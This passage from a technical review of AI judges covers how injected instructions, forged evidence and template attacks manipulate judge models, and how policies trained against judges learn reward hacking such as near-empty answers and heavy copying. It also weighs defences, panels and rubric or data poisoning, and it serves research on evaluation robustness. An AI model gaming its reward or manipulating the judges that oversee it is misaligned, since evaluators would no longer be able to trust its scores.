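These calculations assume that the judge has the same error rates on the calibration set and on the outputs it later judges. Suppose that the tested model, or someone who can influence its outputs, learns to produce failures that the judge often misses, and TPR falls from 0.90 to 0.50. A model that fails 12% of the time would normally have a flagged rate of 0.12 × 0.90 + 0.88 × 0.10 = 19.6%, well above the critical value of 15.6%, and would fail the test. Under attack, its flagged rate drops to 0.12 × 0.50 + 0.88 × 0.10 = 14.8%, and it passes.

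Allowing for sampling noise, the unsafe model would receive a certificate about 72% of the time. More judge labels would only make the misleading 14.8% figure more precise. More human labels on ordinary outputs would make the model more likely to pass, because they would shrink the safety margin and raise the critical value towards 18%. A model that fails almost 20% of the time could then pass.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) derives the resulting bias in the corrected failure rate, and its formula matches Fiedler's for a shared calibration. Here the bias is 0.12 × (−0.40)/0.80 = −0.06, so a failure rate of 12% is estimated as 6%.

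A judge's TPR can fall even below the assumed 0.50. When Eiras and colleagues modified harmful outputs to mislead safety judges while leaving the harmful content in place, WildGuard's miss rate rose from 2% to 100%. It also stopped flagging harmless outputs, so its flagged rate would have been zero for any model. The HarmBench classifier did better against most modifications, but the strongest one raised its miss rate from 12% to 94%.

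A judge's error rates can also change without an attacker. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of human-labelled runs by web-browsing agents. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. The analysis doesn't show that length caused the drop, but a calibration set of short runs would have given the wrong error rates for long ones.

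### What calibrating on attacked outputs repairs

If the developer knows about the attack, people can label attacked outputs and measure the judge's TPR on them. If that TPR is 0.50, α' falls from 18% to 14% and the critical value from 15.6% to 11.6%. The model with the 14.8% flagged rate now correctly fails. But the test is also much stricter, since a model would need a true failure rate of about 3.9% to have an even chance of passing.

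The acceptable outputs in the calibration set need as much care as the failures. If they are unusually hard to judge, the estimated FPR will be too high and the threshold too lenient. For example, the human-labelled sample for the MLCommons panel of judges was probably harder than the benchmark itself. With that sample's error rates and a 10% limit, the threshold α' would be about 42%, so the benchmark's overall flagged rate would pass easily, whatever the true failure rate.

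Calibrating a judge on known attacks doesn't bound how far a new attack can lower its TPR. If a new attack cuts TPR to 0.10, the model that fails 12% of the time has a flagged rate of 10% and passes again. An attacker can keep trying variations after the developer has fixed the threshold, and the developer can't learn how the judge handles a variation that succeeds by labeling thousands more examples of the old attacks. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) has the same limitation, because its certificate for a safety judge can cover adversarial prompts only if the certification sample and future outputs come from the same distribution.

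Rechecking the judge on old examples wouldn't reveal a new attack either. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses human-labelled anchor items to tell whether a change in scores comes from the judge or the tested system. This can catch an unannounced update to the judge, but a new attack exploits a weakness the judge already had, so the judge's verdicts on the anchor items would stay the same.

Ameur and colleagues propose having people label a random sample of the outputs under test. The evaluator first predicts each output's chance of failure from the judge's verdict and other features. For each output that a person labels, the evaluator adds the prediction's error, divided by the probability of choosing that output for labelling. On average, these corrections cancel the judge's mistakes even if the predictions are badly wrong. In a simulation with 48 kinds of agent run, estimating the judge's error rates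 separately for each kind gave an average error of 18.8 points with 600 calibration labels and 7.7 points with 4,800. Randomly auditing 12% of the runs kept the average error at about two points.

They also provide a sequence of confidence intervals with a finite-sample guarantee that holds however often the evaluator checks the results. In 200 simulated audits, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true failure rate at every check only 53.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the sequence, whose intervals are wider. The guarantee requires the true rate to stay fixed, so it fails if a new attack changes the model's failure rate partway through. It still holds if an attack fools only the judge, because people still label the audited outputs correctly. However, auditing 10% of 10,000 outputs would take 1,000 human labels, and if the attack has made the judge useless, all the information about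 the failure rate comes from those labels.

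## Models trained against a judge learn to please it

Training a model on a judge's scores can raise the judge's error rates even if nobody intends an attack, because it makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those the judge scores highly by mistake.

Here a positive is a correct answer.

### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model in training is the policy, and the score is its reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, works like this:

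1. The policy writes several answers to the same question.
2. The judge scores each one, often with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm makes every word of an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every word of an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

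Suppose a question is too hard for the policy and all eight of its answers are wrong, but the judge accepts one. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the accepted answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. If the judge had rejected all eight, every advantage would have been zero and the question would have had no effect on training. The policy therefore learns from questions beyond its ability only when the judge makes a mistake.

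A policy can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses without any information about the judge. It samples its answers at random, so some happen to exploit a weakness. Training makes that type of answer more common, which earns it more rewards, and this continues as long as the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. A trick that works 20% of the time will therefore spread if the policy's other answers pass 5% of the time, but not if they pass 60% of the time.

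*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses this logic to predict which errors a policy will exploit. It measures how often the policy produces a type of answer before training and how often the judge accepts it. If the policy produces the type 4% of the time and the judge accepts 10% of those answers, the policy gets about one undeserved reward per training step in the study's set-up, or about 300 over 300 steps. A policy had exploited a deliberately flawed judge after roughly that many undeserved rewards. The method is sensible and takes few resources, but it misses any type of answer that nobody thought to measure.

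### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this problem by accident, as described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a policy on reasoning questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judging each answer against a reference answer. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). It had stopped solving the questions and wrote only a stock opening for a solution, and the judge kept marking these answers as correct.

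They then gave a range of judges ten near-empty answers, some only punctuation and some only an introductory phrase. These are the shares that the judges accepted on a set of factual and commonsense questions:

| Judge | Average over the ten | Most successful of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
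| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Multi-sub RM, a model trained as a verifier | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Master-RM-32B, retrained by Zhao and colleagues | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Master-RM-7B, retrained by Zhao and colleagues | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, a policy would gain by giving up on any question where the judge accepted its real answers less than 70% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did much better than the 72-billion one, so a larger judge isn't necessarily safer. Asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority vote didn't reliably help. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially, perhaps because a strong judge that sees the question solves it and then compares the reference with its own solution instead of the policy's.

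Zhao and colleagues built the Master-RM verifiers by adding 20,000 examples to the 160,000 graded answers used for Multi-sub RM. Each added example was only the first sentence of a model's solution, labeled "incorrect". None of these sentences matched the ten test answers. The smaller verifier remained good at ordinary judging, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 against human labels on 500 answers.

The improvement is narrower than "near-zero" error suggests. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the larger verifier still accepted one near-empty answer 5.1% of the time, and the smaller accepted another 2.9% of the time. Multi-sub RM accepted one of these answers 11.5% of the time. The original 160,000 grades also came from Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that had originally failed, so the new verifiers may have inherited its mistakes on full-length answers.

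Some later judges look safer by the exposure measure. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* audited one judge for which two types of bad answer would each have earned fewer than 0.17 undeserved rewards per step, or about 50 over a full run, even if the policy had always produced them at its highest rate. That implies the judge accepted at most about 1.5% of these answers. The study did not train a policy against this judge because the exposure was judged too low to justify a run, so the judge's safety in training is an untested prediction.

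### Copying as the safest answer

Empty answers are easy to spot once someone reads them. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a policy can exploit a judge with text that looks respectable. A RAG system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, and a language model, the generator, writes an answer from them. This should reduce invented claims, so evaluators often measure faithfulness, the degree to which the passages support the answer. *Ragas* (2023), which introduced a popular set of RAG metrics, has a language model split the answer into statements and check each one against the passages. The score is

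F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| the number that the passages support, according to the model. Three supported statements out of four give 0.75. The metric is reference-free, meaning that nobody has to supply a correct answer. But as *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which describes a screening system for environmental law, points out, a report that relies on the wrong passage can still count as faithful.

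The metric also favours responses that copy the passages word for word, since these avoid deductions for unsupported claims. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), RAGAS gave all 20 hand-labelled responses less than full marks, including five that the author considered free of unsupported claims. It treated anything the passages didn't state as unsupported, including simple arithmetic on their figures and admissions that the information was missing.

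*Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) trained generators with GRPO and a related algorithm, GDPO, and the resulting policies copied heavily. The training reward came from lexical proxies instead of the judges' scores. These proxies approximate the judges' criteria with calculations on an answer's words that take little compute, and some rewarded overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages. The study shows that optimising a crude imitation of a judge's criteria can be enough to produce outputs that exploit the judge, but it doesn't measure the effect of training directly on RAGAS scores.

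Nagori tested two fixes for gaming, a format penalty and a cleaning step, by training with neither, each alone, and both together. Each combination ran with the same six random seeds, so that chance differences between runs would not be mistaken for effects of the fixes. The copy rate was 0.99 with the format penalty and 0.27 with cleaning alone, so the penalty, a common fix, made copying much worse.

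The penalty stopped growing beyond a certain point, which suggests one explanation. If every answer in a group receives the maximum penalty, GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's mean, so it no longer affects training. The penalty may also have made other ways of gaming the reward less effective, leaving copying as the best option.

Copying also made faithfulness harder to measure. RAGAS returned no faithfulness score for 28% to 41% of the answers from heavily copying policies, compared with 4% to 7% of the untrained model's answers to the same questions. Suppose a copying policy averages 0.95 on the 59% of its answers that get a score. Its average over all answers could be between 0.56 and 0.97, depending on what the missing scores would have been. If the untrained model averages 0.85 with 7% missing, its range is 0.79 to 0.86. The ranges overlap, so an evaluator can't tell from the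 scores which is more faithful, and readers who see only the averages won't know this.

Nagori tested the quality of the answers on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with known answers of yes, no or maybe. When only answers that a policy stated itself were counted, the trained policies averaged 0.21 accuracy and the untrained model 0.51. Random guessing would score about 0.33, so the trained policies must often have stated no answer. A reference-free judge would still rate the copied text as highly faithful.

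Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more were less accurate (r = −0.74). With so few policies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.9. Accuracy also depended on how a policy copied. Pasting in a passage after stating an answer added clutter but didn't reduce accuracy, nor did repeating the question inside formatting tags. Copying appeared in three model families and on a general-knowledge benchmark. It also occurred every time on papers published after the models' training data ended, so memorised text can't explain it.

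### When the checker itself is the reward

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, provide the more direct test. Their reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a 7-billion-parameter checking model considered supported by the retrieved passages. They write it as

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

where ρ is the share of sentences that the policy copied, s_c is the share of copied sentences that count as supported, and s_a is the same share for sentences the policy wrote itself. In one dataset, human labellers found 1.9% of copied sentences unsupported and 12.2% of the others. With those figures, a policy that copies 40% of its sentences gets a reward of 0.92 and one that copies everything gets 0.98, even though its own writing is no more reliable.

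They trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward and tested it on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers. Exact match is the share of expected short answers that appear in the response. An empty sentence is one that the checker accepts based on the question alone. For example, if the question is about a song, a sentence saying that the song was released is empty.

| Measure | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with a drift penalty | GRPO with a copying penalty |
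|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 87.1% | 98.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| Exact match | 45.5% | 27.6% | 41.8% | 20.2% |
| Copied text | 38.8% | 72.8% | 39.2% | 11.8% |
| Words per answer | 73.5 | 13.7 | 60.0 | 36.9 |
| Empty sentences | 21.5% | 18.1% | 28.5% | 67.4% |
| Refusals | 6.1% | 0.0% | 14.7% | 64.5% |

The reward rose in every trained version, while exact match fell. Under plain GRPO, exact match fell partly because a 14-word response has little room for several expected answers, but the reader still misses those answers. The drift penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the original model, kept copying steady but more than doubled refusals. The model trained with the copying penalty declined most questions.

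Part of the problem is that GRPO gives every sentence the advantage computed for the whole answer. Among the sentences whose probability it changed, it made 72.0% of the copied ones more likely, and 75.5% of those that the policy had written itself and supported properly. Pham and colleagues therefore credit each sentence separately, and only if it is supported, isn't copied and adds information beyond the question. In the median test, this cut the error rate of the policy's own sentences by 38% and produced 46% more supported ones.

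The proof that training never reinforces a sentence without credit is sound, but it relies on the checker's verdict about which sentences deserve credit. The copying test counts only exact matches, so a policy could pass it by changing a few words in each copied sentence. Two LLM judges that compared whole answers rated the new method's answers only about as good as the untrained model's.

### What each remedy leaves open

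| Remedy | What a trained model could still exploit |
|---|---|
| Retrained verifier | Wrong answers unlike the examples used in retraining |
| Reference answers | Mistakes in comparing the answer with the reference, and lucky guesses |
| Independent ground truth | Anything the ground truth doesn't measure, such as clutter around a correct answer |
| Held-out judge | Errors that it shares with the training judge, and gaps in a shared rubric |

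Retraining a verifier is worthwhile for a known weakness, but for an unknown one the developer has to wait until a policy exploits it and someone notices.

Giving a judge the reference answer does not always stop it from accepting bad answers. The judge that accepted empty answers in 2025 had been given the reference. A program can compare the answer with the reference instead. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) describes several such programs for mathematics, including one that requires an exact character match and one that accepts numbers within 0.0001 of the reference. Both give no reward for an empty answer, but they suit only questions with short, definite answers, and they still give full reward for a correct guess.

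Rubrics let judges score open-ended work, which often has no single right answer. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a judge could give high scores to responses that merely claimed to be correct. The remedy was to tell the judge to ignore such claims and to quote supporting text from the response for each criterion about content. Scores fell, and most of the drop came from regrading with these instructions, before a further check on the quoted lines. A policy could still learn to write lines that resemble what a criterion requires.

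Held-out judges, which play no part in training, catch some of this exploitation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, policies trained on weak verifiers in medicine and science made large gains that disappeared under stronger reference verifiers. Training on a stronger verifier reduced the exploitation but didn't end it. Where the rubric omitted important kinds of failure, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. A held-out judge should therefore differ from the training judge in its criteria as well as its weights.

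Scorers with different names aren't always independent. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, three of the five scorers turned out to run the same unit tests on programming tasks. Their agreement would not have been evidence of anything, so the study withholds those results. Pham and colleagues took more care, measuring errors with a model from another family and having people confirm the improvement, but one of their held-out checkers came from the same MiniCheck project as the checker used in training.

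Independent ground truth is the best of the four remedies for measuring whether training worked, as long as it isn't used in the reward. If it is, the policy can exploit whatever the ground truth leaves out.

### Why the training judge can't measure progress

Training raises the reward whether the policy gets better at the task or better at exploiting the judge, so the score alone doesn't show which happened. Correcting the score with the judge's previously measured error rates doesn't solve the problem, because those rates depend on the mix of wrong answers, which changes during training.

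Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 before a policy trains against it. The policy then learns to write only the near-empty answer that Qwen2.5-72B accepted 70.5% of the time. Its true accuracy is zero, but its raw score is 70.5%. The Rogan-Gladen correction, with the old error rates, raises that score to (0.705 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80, or about 76%, because those rates imply that the judge rejects 90% of wrong answers, when it now rejects only 29.5%.

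Human labels on a new random sample of the trained policy's answers would immediately show whether it has learned to please the judge, but the developer needs new labels whenever further training changes the policy's outputs.

A held-out judge can also lose its independence gradually. If a developer saves ten versions of a policy during training and releases the one that the held-out judge scores highest, this favours versions that benefit from the judge's errors. Selecting among ten versions optimises against the judge much less than thousands of training steps would, but the winning score still overstates the version's quality on average. The developer can use the judge to choose a version and then report that version's quality from labels that played no part in the choice.

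## Judges under deliberate attack: RobustJudge and Alibaba's PAI-Judge

A person who submits work to a judge can look for its weaknesses deliberately, whereas a policy in training finds them by accident. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RobustJudge, a test suite that measures how often such attacks work and how well defences stop them. The attacker can change only the submission, not the judge, its prompt or a competing answer. A student who submits an essay for a model to mark is in this position, as is a company that enters its model on a leaderboard.

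### How a candidate can steer its judge

A program can send commands and data to a database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A judge instead reads the rubric and the candidate as one text, and only its training stops it from following an instruction inside the candidate. Ordinary security measures such as digital signatures don't help either, because a signature proves only that a submission came from its author, who in this case is the attacker.

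A candidate can also mislead a judge with false evidence, such as a claim that someone has already checked the work. A judge that follows none of the instructions in the candidate could still accept this claim as true, because its job is to weigh what the candidate contains.

### What RobustJudge counts as a success

The current version of RobustJudge covers 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models. The review by Al Masoud and colleagues gives lower counts from an older version. Eight of the attacks use fixed templates, and the other seven search automatically for a submission that scores well. The tests span eight tasks, including translation, summarisation, programming and mathematics. For each question, a small model wrote a deliberately poor answer, and people confirmed that it was poor. RobustJudge then tested whether the attacks could improve the verdict on that answer.

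In pairwise judging, the judge compares the attacked answer with a good reference answer, in both orders. An attack counts as successful whenever the judge fails to choose the reference. The success rate includes mistakes the judge would have made without the attack, so it is an upper limit on the manipulation rate.

In pointwise judging, the judge gives a score from 1 to 10, and the measure also allows for changes in the answer's quality:

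adjusted gain = 0.1 × (change in score) − (change in quality)

For translation, the quality figure comes from BLEURT, a program that compares an answer with the reference. Any gain above zero counts as a success, which is too generous. Suppose the judge gives an answer 3 out of 10 both before and after the attack, but the inserted text lowers the BLEURT score from 0.40 to 0.38. The adjusted gain is +0.02, so the attack counts as a success even though the judge's score did not change.

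The strongest attack, a template that combines several known tricks, succeeded 94.6% of the time in pointwise judging and 51.1% of the time in pairwise judging. The pairwise figure is more informative. Pairwise success rates averaged 74.0% for code summaries and 69.6% for text summaries, but only about 30% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge, where the right answer is less a matter of opinion. The search-based attacks generally did worse than the best template, but each had a fixed budget that a determined attacker could exceed.

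### Which models resist

In pointwise tests of ten judges, models trained specifically for judging had almost the same average manipulation rate as general-purpose models (75.5% and 75.6%). JudgeLM-13B had the lowest rate, at 62.3%, but individual attacks succeeded against it between 27% and 96% of the time. GPT-5's rate was 82.8%, although its average adjusted gain was only 0.12, or about one point out of ten.

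Newer models resist crude attacks much better. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five LLM judges, including GPT-6 Astra, on harmful requests. Direct attempts to override the judge or justify the request got at most 6% of blocked requests through. These successes may be noise, because the judges changed 4% to 8.6% of their decisions when given the same input again.

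False evidence worked better. In a phishing detection task, GPT-6 Astra let through 33% of the phishing emails it had previously caught once forged data was attached to them. The three judges from the Chinese GLM family let through 8% to 11%. Each rate is based on fewer than 100 emails, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the two families is large.

The change with the largest effect on GPT-6 Astra got 56% of blocked harmful requests through, but it also narrowed each one to a request for a general explanation. Li, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that passing the narrower requests could be correct. Because an alteration can change the right answer, an attack test needs new human labels for the altered material.

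### The test of PAI-Judge

Alibaba Cloud sells a judging service called PAI-Judge and a second version, PAI-Judge-Plus. Both score an answer from 0 to 10 on five qualities, such as accuracy and fluency, and give an overall score. Li, Xu and colleagues could see only these scores, and Alibaba did not disclose the models, prompts or defences behind them.

Six standard attacks barely changed PAI-Judge's scores, and an automated search guided by those scores didn't reliably raise them. The team then added irrelevant text to the optimised answer without correcting its errors. As the amount of added text varied, PAI-Judge's overall score ranged from about 4 to 8. PAI-Judge-Plus's overall score dropped to about 1 at some lengths and reached about 8 at another.

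The test used a single answer, so it can't show how often the attack works. The scores also moved both up and down, which suggests an unstable judge more than one the attacker can control precisely. But an attacker who sees every score can submit whichever version did best. A service could make this harder by limiting repeated submissions and returning less detailed scores.

### What the eight defences cost

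Li, Xu and colleagues compared the defences on translation:

| Defence | Manipulation rate | Ordinary performance kept | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 100% | None |
| Re-tokenisation | 16.8% | 29.7% | No extra model calls |
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% | 43.3% | Two perplexity calculations |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 21.7% | 40.0% | One calculation per passage, plus one |
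| LLM detector | 27.3% | 66.7% | One model call |
| Delimiters | 61.1% | 93.4% | No extra model calls |
| Instructions repeated after the candidate | 63.8% | 92.2% | No extra model calls |
| Warning in the prompt | 61.8% | 93.0% | No extra model calls |
| Adapted StruQ | 59.8% (66.3% without it) | 84.1% | No extra model calls |

For the filters and the detector, "ordinary performance" is the share of honest submissions they accept. For the other defences, it is how closely the judge's scores on honest submissions match those it gave before.

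Re-tokenisation splits the text into different, usually smaller, tokens. The characters stay the same, but the judge no longer receives the familiar token sequences that an attack relies on. This cut the manipulation rate the most. However, the judge also relies on familiar sequences to assess honest answers, and it kept less than a third of its ordinary performance.

A perplexity filter rejects text that looks unnatural, judged by how poorly a language model predicts it. The windowed version checks each passage separately, so a long normal answer can't hide a short strange passage. Both filters rejected more than half of honest submissions. They are also poorly suited to catching attacks written in fluent prose. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) describes style changes that preserve an answer's meaning and get past automated detectors.

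The LLM detector uses a model to check whether the submission contains an attack before the judge sees it. It had the best combined score of the eight defences, 30.3%, which is the average of the manipulation rate (27.3%) and the ordinary performance lost (33.3%). But an undefended judge, with a manipulation rate of 59.7% and no performance lost, would score 29.9%, which is slightly better.

The combined score gives attacked and honest submissions equal weight, but most real services receive far more honest ones. If a manipulated verdict and a wrongly rejected submission are equally harmful, the detector is worth using only when more than about half of submissions are attacks. If a manipulated verdict is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 9%. Weighting the harm that way might be reasonable for a release test but probably not for marking homework.

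Combining filters helps less than you would expect from their separate results. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) found that their strongest attack evaded a perplexity check 58% of the time, a filter for known phrases 64% of the time and a trained classifier 68% of the time. If the filters missed attacks independently, the attack would evade all three 25% of the time, but the measured rate was 42%. They don't report how often the filters wrongly flag honest text, so we don't know how many false alarms using all three would cause.

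### Separating instructions from data

Four of the eight defences are meant to make the boundary between the rubric and the candidate clearer. They put markers around the candidate, repeat the judge's instructions after it, warn the judge about manipulation, or use a structured format. The first three preserved over 92% of ordinary performance but did not reduce manipulation. Markers only help if the judge has learned to treat the text inside them as material to evaluate, not as instructions.

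The structured format comes from StruQ, which also trains the model to respect the boundary. Li, Xu and colleagues used the format and removed reserved markers from the candidate, but did not retrain the judge. Manipulation fell by 6.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points across the six translation directions, so the benefit is uncertain.

TypeSafe AI's Jev, a commercial safety judge, separates the developer's questions from the submitted material more thoroughly. It takes them in different fields and returns only a probability for each permitted answer. Li, Huang and colleagues found that forged data never got Jev to allow a harmful request it had blocked, but the strongest forgeries got it to pass 19% to 29% of the phishing emails it had flagged. Separation can keep the judge from following instructions in the submitted material, but the judge still has to assess which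 claims in that material are true.

Jev was also faster than the LLM judges, taking 0.7 seconds per decision compared with 4 to 24 seconds. However, it wrongly flagged 27% of harmless requests, while the LLM judges wrongly flagged 9% to 17%.

The eight defences show a consistent trade-off. Those that left the candidate's text intact did little to stop attacks, while those that broke up or rejected text also harmed honest submissions. A judge can't discard everything that looks like an instruction, because instructions may be part of the work, as in a faithful translation of a manual or the outputs in a jailbreak test.

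### Choosing the judge's prompt template

A prompt template decides what the judge does before it gives a verdict. Some templates ask only for a choice, while others ask for an explanation or tell the judge to write its own answer first, which gives it something to compare the candidates with. Li, Xu and colleagues tested three common templates, then improved one by changing a component at a time and keeping the version that best resisted a particular attack. These are the average pairwise manipulation rates under three attacks:

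| Template | OpenChat-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 11% | 12% | 40% |
| Arena-Hard | 2% | 15% | 62% |
| Google Vertex | 3% | 10% | 44% |
| Optimised | 6% | 4% | 18% |

The best template depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B's rate, for example, was 1% with Arena-Hard and 43% with Google Vertex. An evaluator who changes the model but keeps the old template could therefore lose most of the protection without noticing.

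The optimised template did much better on Qwen and Mistral, but the claim that it "consistently outperforms" the others is wrong for OpenChat, the model the team used to optimise it. On the attack used in the optimisation, OpenChat's rate rose from 3.3% with Arena-Hard, the starting template, to 14.2% with the optimised one. The team optimised the template only on Chinese-to-English translation, and the improvement may not have carried over to the other languages.

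The optimised template requires the judge to write its own answer and explain its choice, so each verdict takes more compute. Arena-Hard also requires both, so these steps alone can't explain the improvement. The team did not report how the new template affects accuracy on honest submissions, which an evaluator would need to measure before adopting it.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that none of RobustJudge's attacks were designed to beat a particular defence, so the results in their comparison are closer to a best case for the defences. A real attacker can study a published defence and keep adjusting the submission until it gets through, while the defence usually stays the same.

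In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences for chatbots and AI agents, most of which had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. Two of the defences, marking off trusted text and repeating the user's instructions, had held the success rate of a standard set of attacks to as little as 1%. An automated search designed to beat them succeeded more than 95% of the time. Of four detectors tested, three missed more than 90% of the attacks adapted to them, and the fourth missed 71%.

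Training on known attacks didn't solve the problem either. Against one such defence, attacks succeeded 2% of the time on the standard set but 96% of the time once they were adapted to the defence. The adapted attack on the trained version of StruQ worked in every case tested. Retrained verifiers have the same limitation when a policy finds a new kind of bad answer.

A defence can still be partly effective against attackers who adapt to it. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026), a hardened prompt cut successful injections from 61% to 14%, but an attack designed to get around the prompt raised the rate to 43%. In *The Model Knows Better* (2026), a defence for medical AI systems checks suspicious text against the observations in the case. An attacker who could revise the text after each answer succeeded 54% to 84% of the time without the defence and 27% to 35% with it.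 This improvement is worthwhile, but the defence is far too weak to rely on alone.

Checks in ordinary code have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine defence set-ups against more than 20,000 attacks from a system that learned from its failures. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used a program to check the model's replies for secrets before sending them, and it had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. A judge's verdict is harder to check, because a manipulated score of 8 out of 10 looks the same as a genuine one. For some tasks, though, code can replace the judge, for example by running tests on a submitted program.

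In a fair test of a judge's defence, attackers would know exactly how the defence works and have a realistic budget, and the results would include the number of attempts they made. Even if every attempt failed, that would not prove the defence secure.

### How much a panel helps

A panel can outvote a judge that an attack has fooled. Suppose an attack fools each of seven judges 30% of the time. It wins a majority if it fools at least four of them. If their errors are independent, the probability is

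C(7,4)·0.3⁴·0.7³ + C(7,5)·0.3⁵·0.7² + C(7,6)·0.3⁶·0.7 + 0.3⁷ = 0.126

where C(7,4) is the number of ways to choose four judges from seven. The panel cuts the manipulation rate from 30% to 12.6%, for seven times the computing. If the attack always fools either all seven judges or none, the rate stays at 30% and the extra judges add nothing.

Real panels are somewhere in between, since safety judges often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel contains with the formula

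effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges from seven model families had a φ of 0.39 when judging how pairs of sentences relate, which gives 2.2 effective votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would provide only about 2.6.

Suppose 39% of attacks fool either all seven judges or none, and the judges err independently on the rest. Their errors then have the same correlation of 0.39, and the majority is wrong 0.39 × 30% + 0.61 × 12.6% = 19% of the time. But Kohli measured ordinary errors, and errors under attack could be more or less correlated.

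A majority vote also makes an attack more effective if the attack usually works. If it fools each of seven judges 60% of the time and their errors are independent, it fools the majority 71% of the time. Requiring all seven judges to approve would cut the false-pass rate to 0.02% when each judge is wrong 30% of the time, but only if their errors are independent. Under the same assumption, the panel would reject 52% of good submissions if each judge wrongly rejects 10% of them.

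Maloyan and Namiot reported much better results. Their strongest attack succeeded against individual judges 43% to 74% of the time, but only 27% of the time against panels of five different models and 19% against panels of seven. If the judges had erred independently at their individual rates, the attack should have fooled a majority of the five about 66% of the time. Perhaps success was defined more strictly for panels, or the attacks targeted one judge and worked less well on the others. The study lists only five judge models, so it is unclear which models made up the panels of seven.

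An attacker who knows which models are on the panel could optimise a submission against all of them. Using varied models is still worthwhile because it makes this harder, but measuring how much it helps requires a test in which the attacker targets the whole panel.

### Protecting the rubric and the training data

An edited rubric or poisoned training data can bias a judge on the material it will actually assess without changing its benchmark score. Defences against manipulated candidates do little about either attack, because the fault is in the judge or its instructions. Panels of judges don't help much with a bad rubric. In tests by Ding and colleagues, a majority vote among three judges recovered only 0.1 to 3.7 points of lost accuracy.

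The simplest control is for the operator to record the exact model, prompt, rubric, parser and threshold used for each verdict. If scores later change, an evaluator can rerun old submissions with the old settings and find which change was responsible. Nobody outside Alibaba could do this for PAI-Judge, because Alibaba disclosed no version identifiers for its models. The judge's prompt also needs the same access controls as important software. Maloyan and Namiot's strongest attack succeeded 68.5% of the time when the attacker could alter the judge's prompt, compared with 53.2% when the attacker could alter only the candidate response.

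Someone other than the editor should review changes to the rubric, but reading the new wording isn't enough. In blind comparisons, people preferred Ding and colleagues' harmful rubrics to the originals. A reviewer would learn more by running both versions on the same submissions and reading the cases where the verdict changed.

Hidden test items with trusted labels can catch changes that the reviewer misses, if the items resemble the judge's real work. Ding and colleagues added a second benchmark to the approval test, which reduced the damage in three of four settings but did not reduce the largest loss, 27.9 points. About 20 hidden items from the real material would usually reveal a loss that large, while the 9.5-point loss they found on helpfulness would take roughly 165. The items and their detailed results need to stay hidden from the rubric's editor, who could otherwise adjust the rubric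 to pass.

Hidden items are much less useful against poisoned training data, because the judge behaves normally until it meets the hidden trigger. The operator has to control where the data and the model's weights come from. Tong and colleagues found that an attacker who could only place text on websites raised a submission's scores by 20%, while one who controlled the judge's weights raised them from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. Downloading a judge therefore carries the larger risk. Comparing its verdicts with those of a judge trained on different data could reveal a submitter whom only the downloaded judge favours.

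## AI peer review: manipulation that resembles ordinary editing

Most of RobustJudge's attacks add text that doesn't belong in an honest submission, but authors who want a better verdict from an AI reviewer may only need to reword what they have written.

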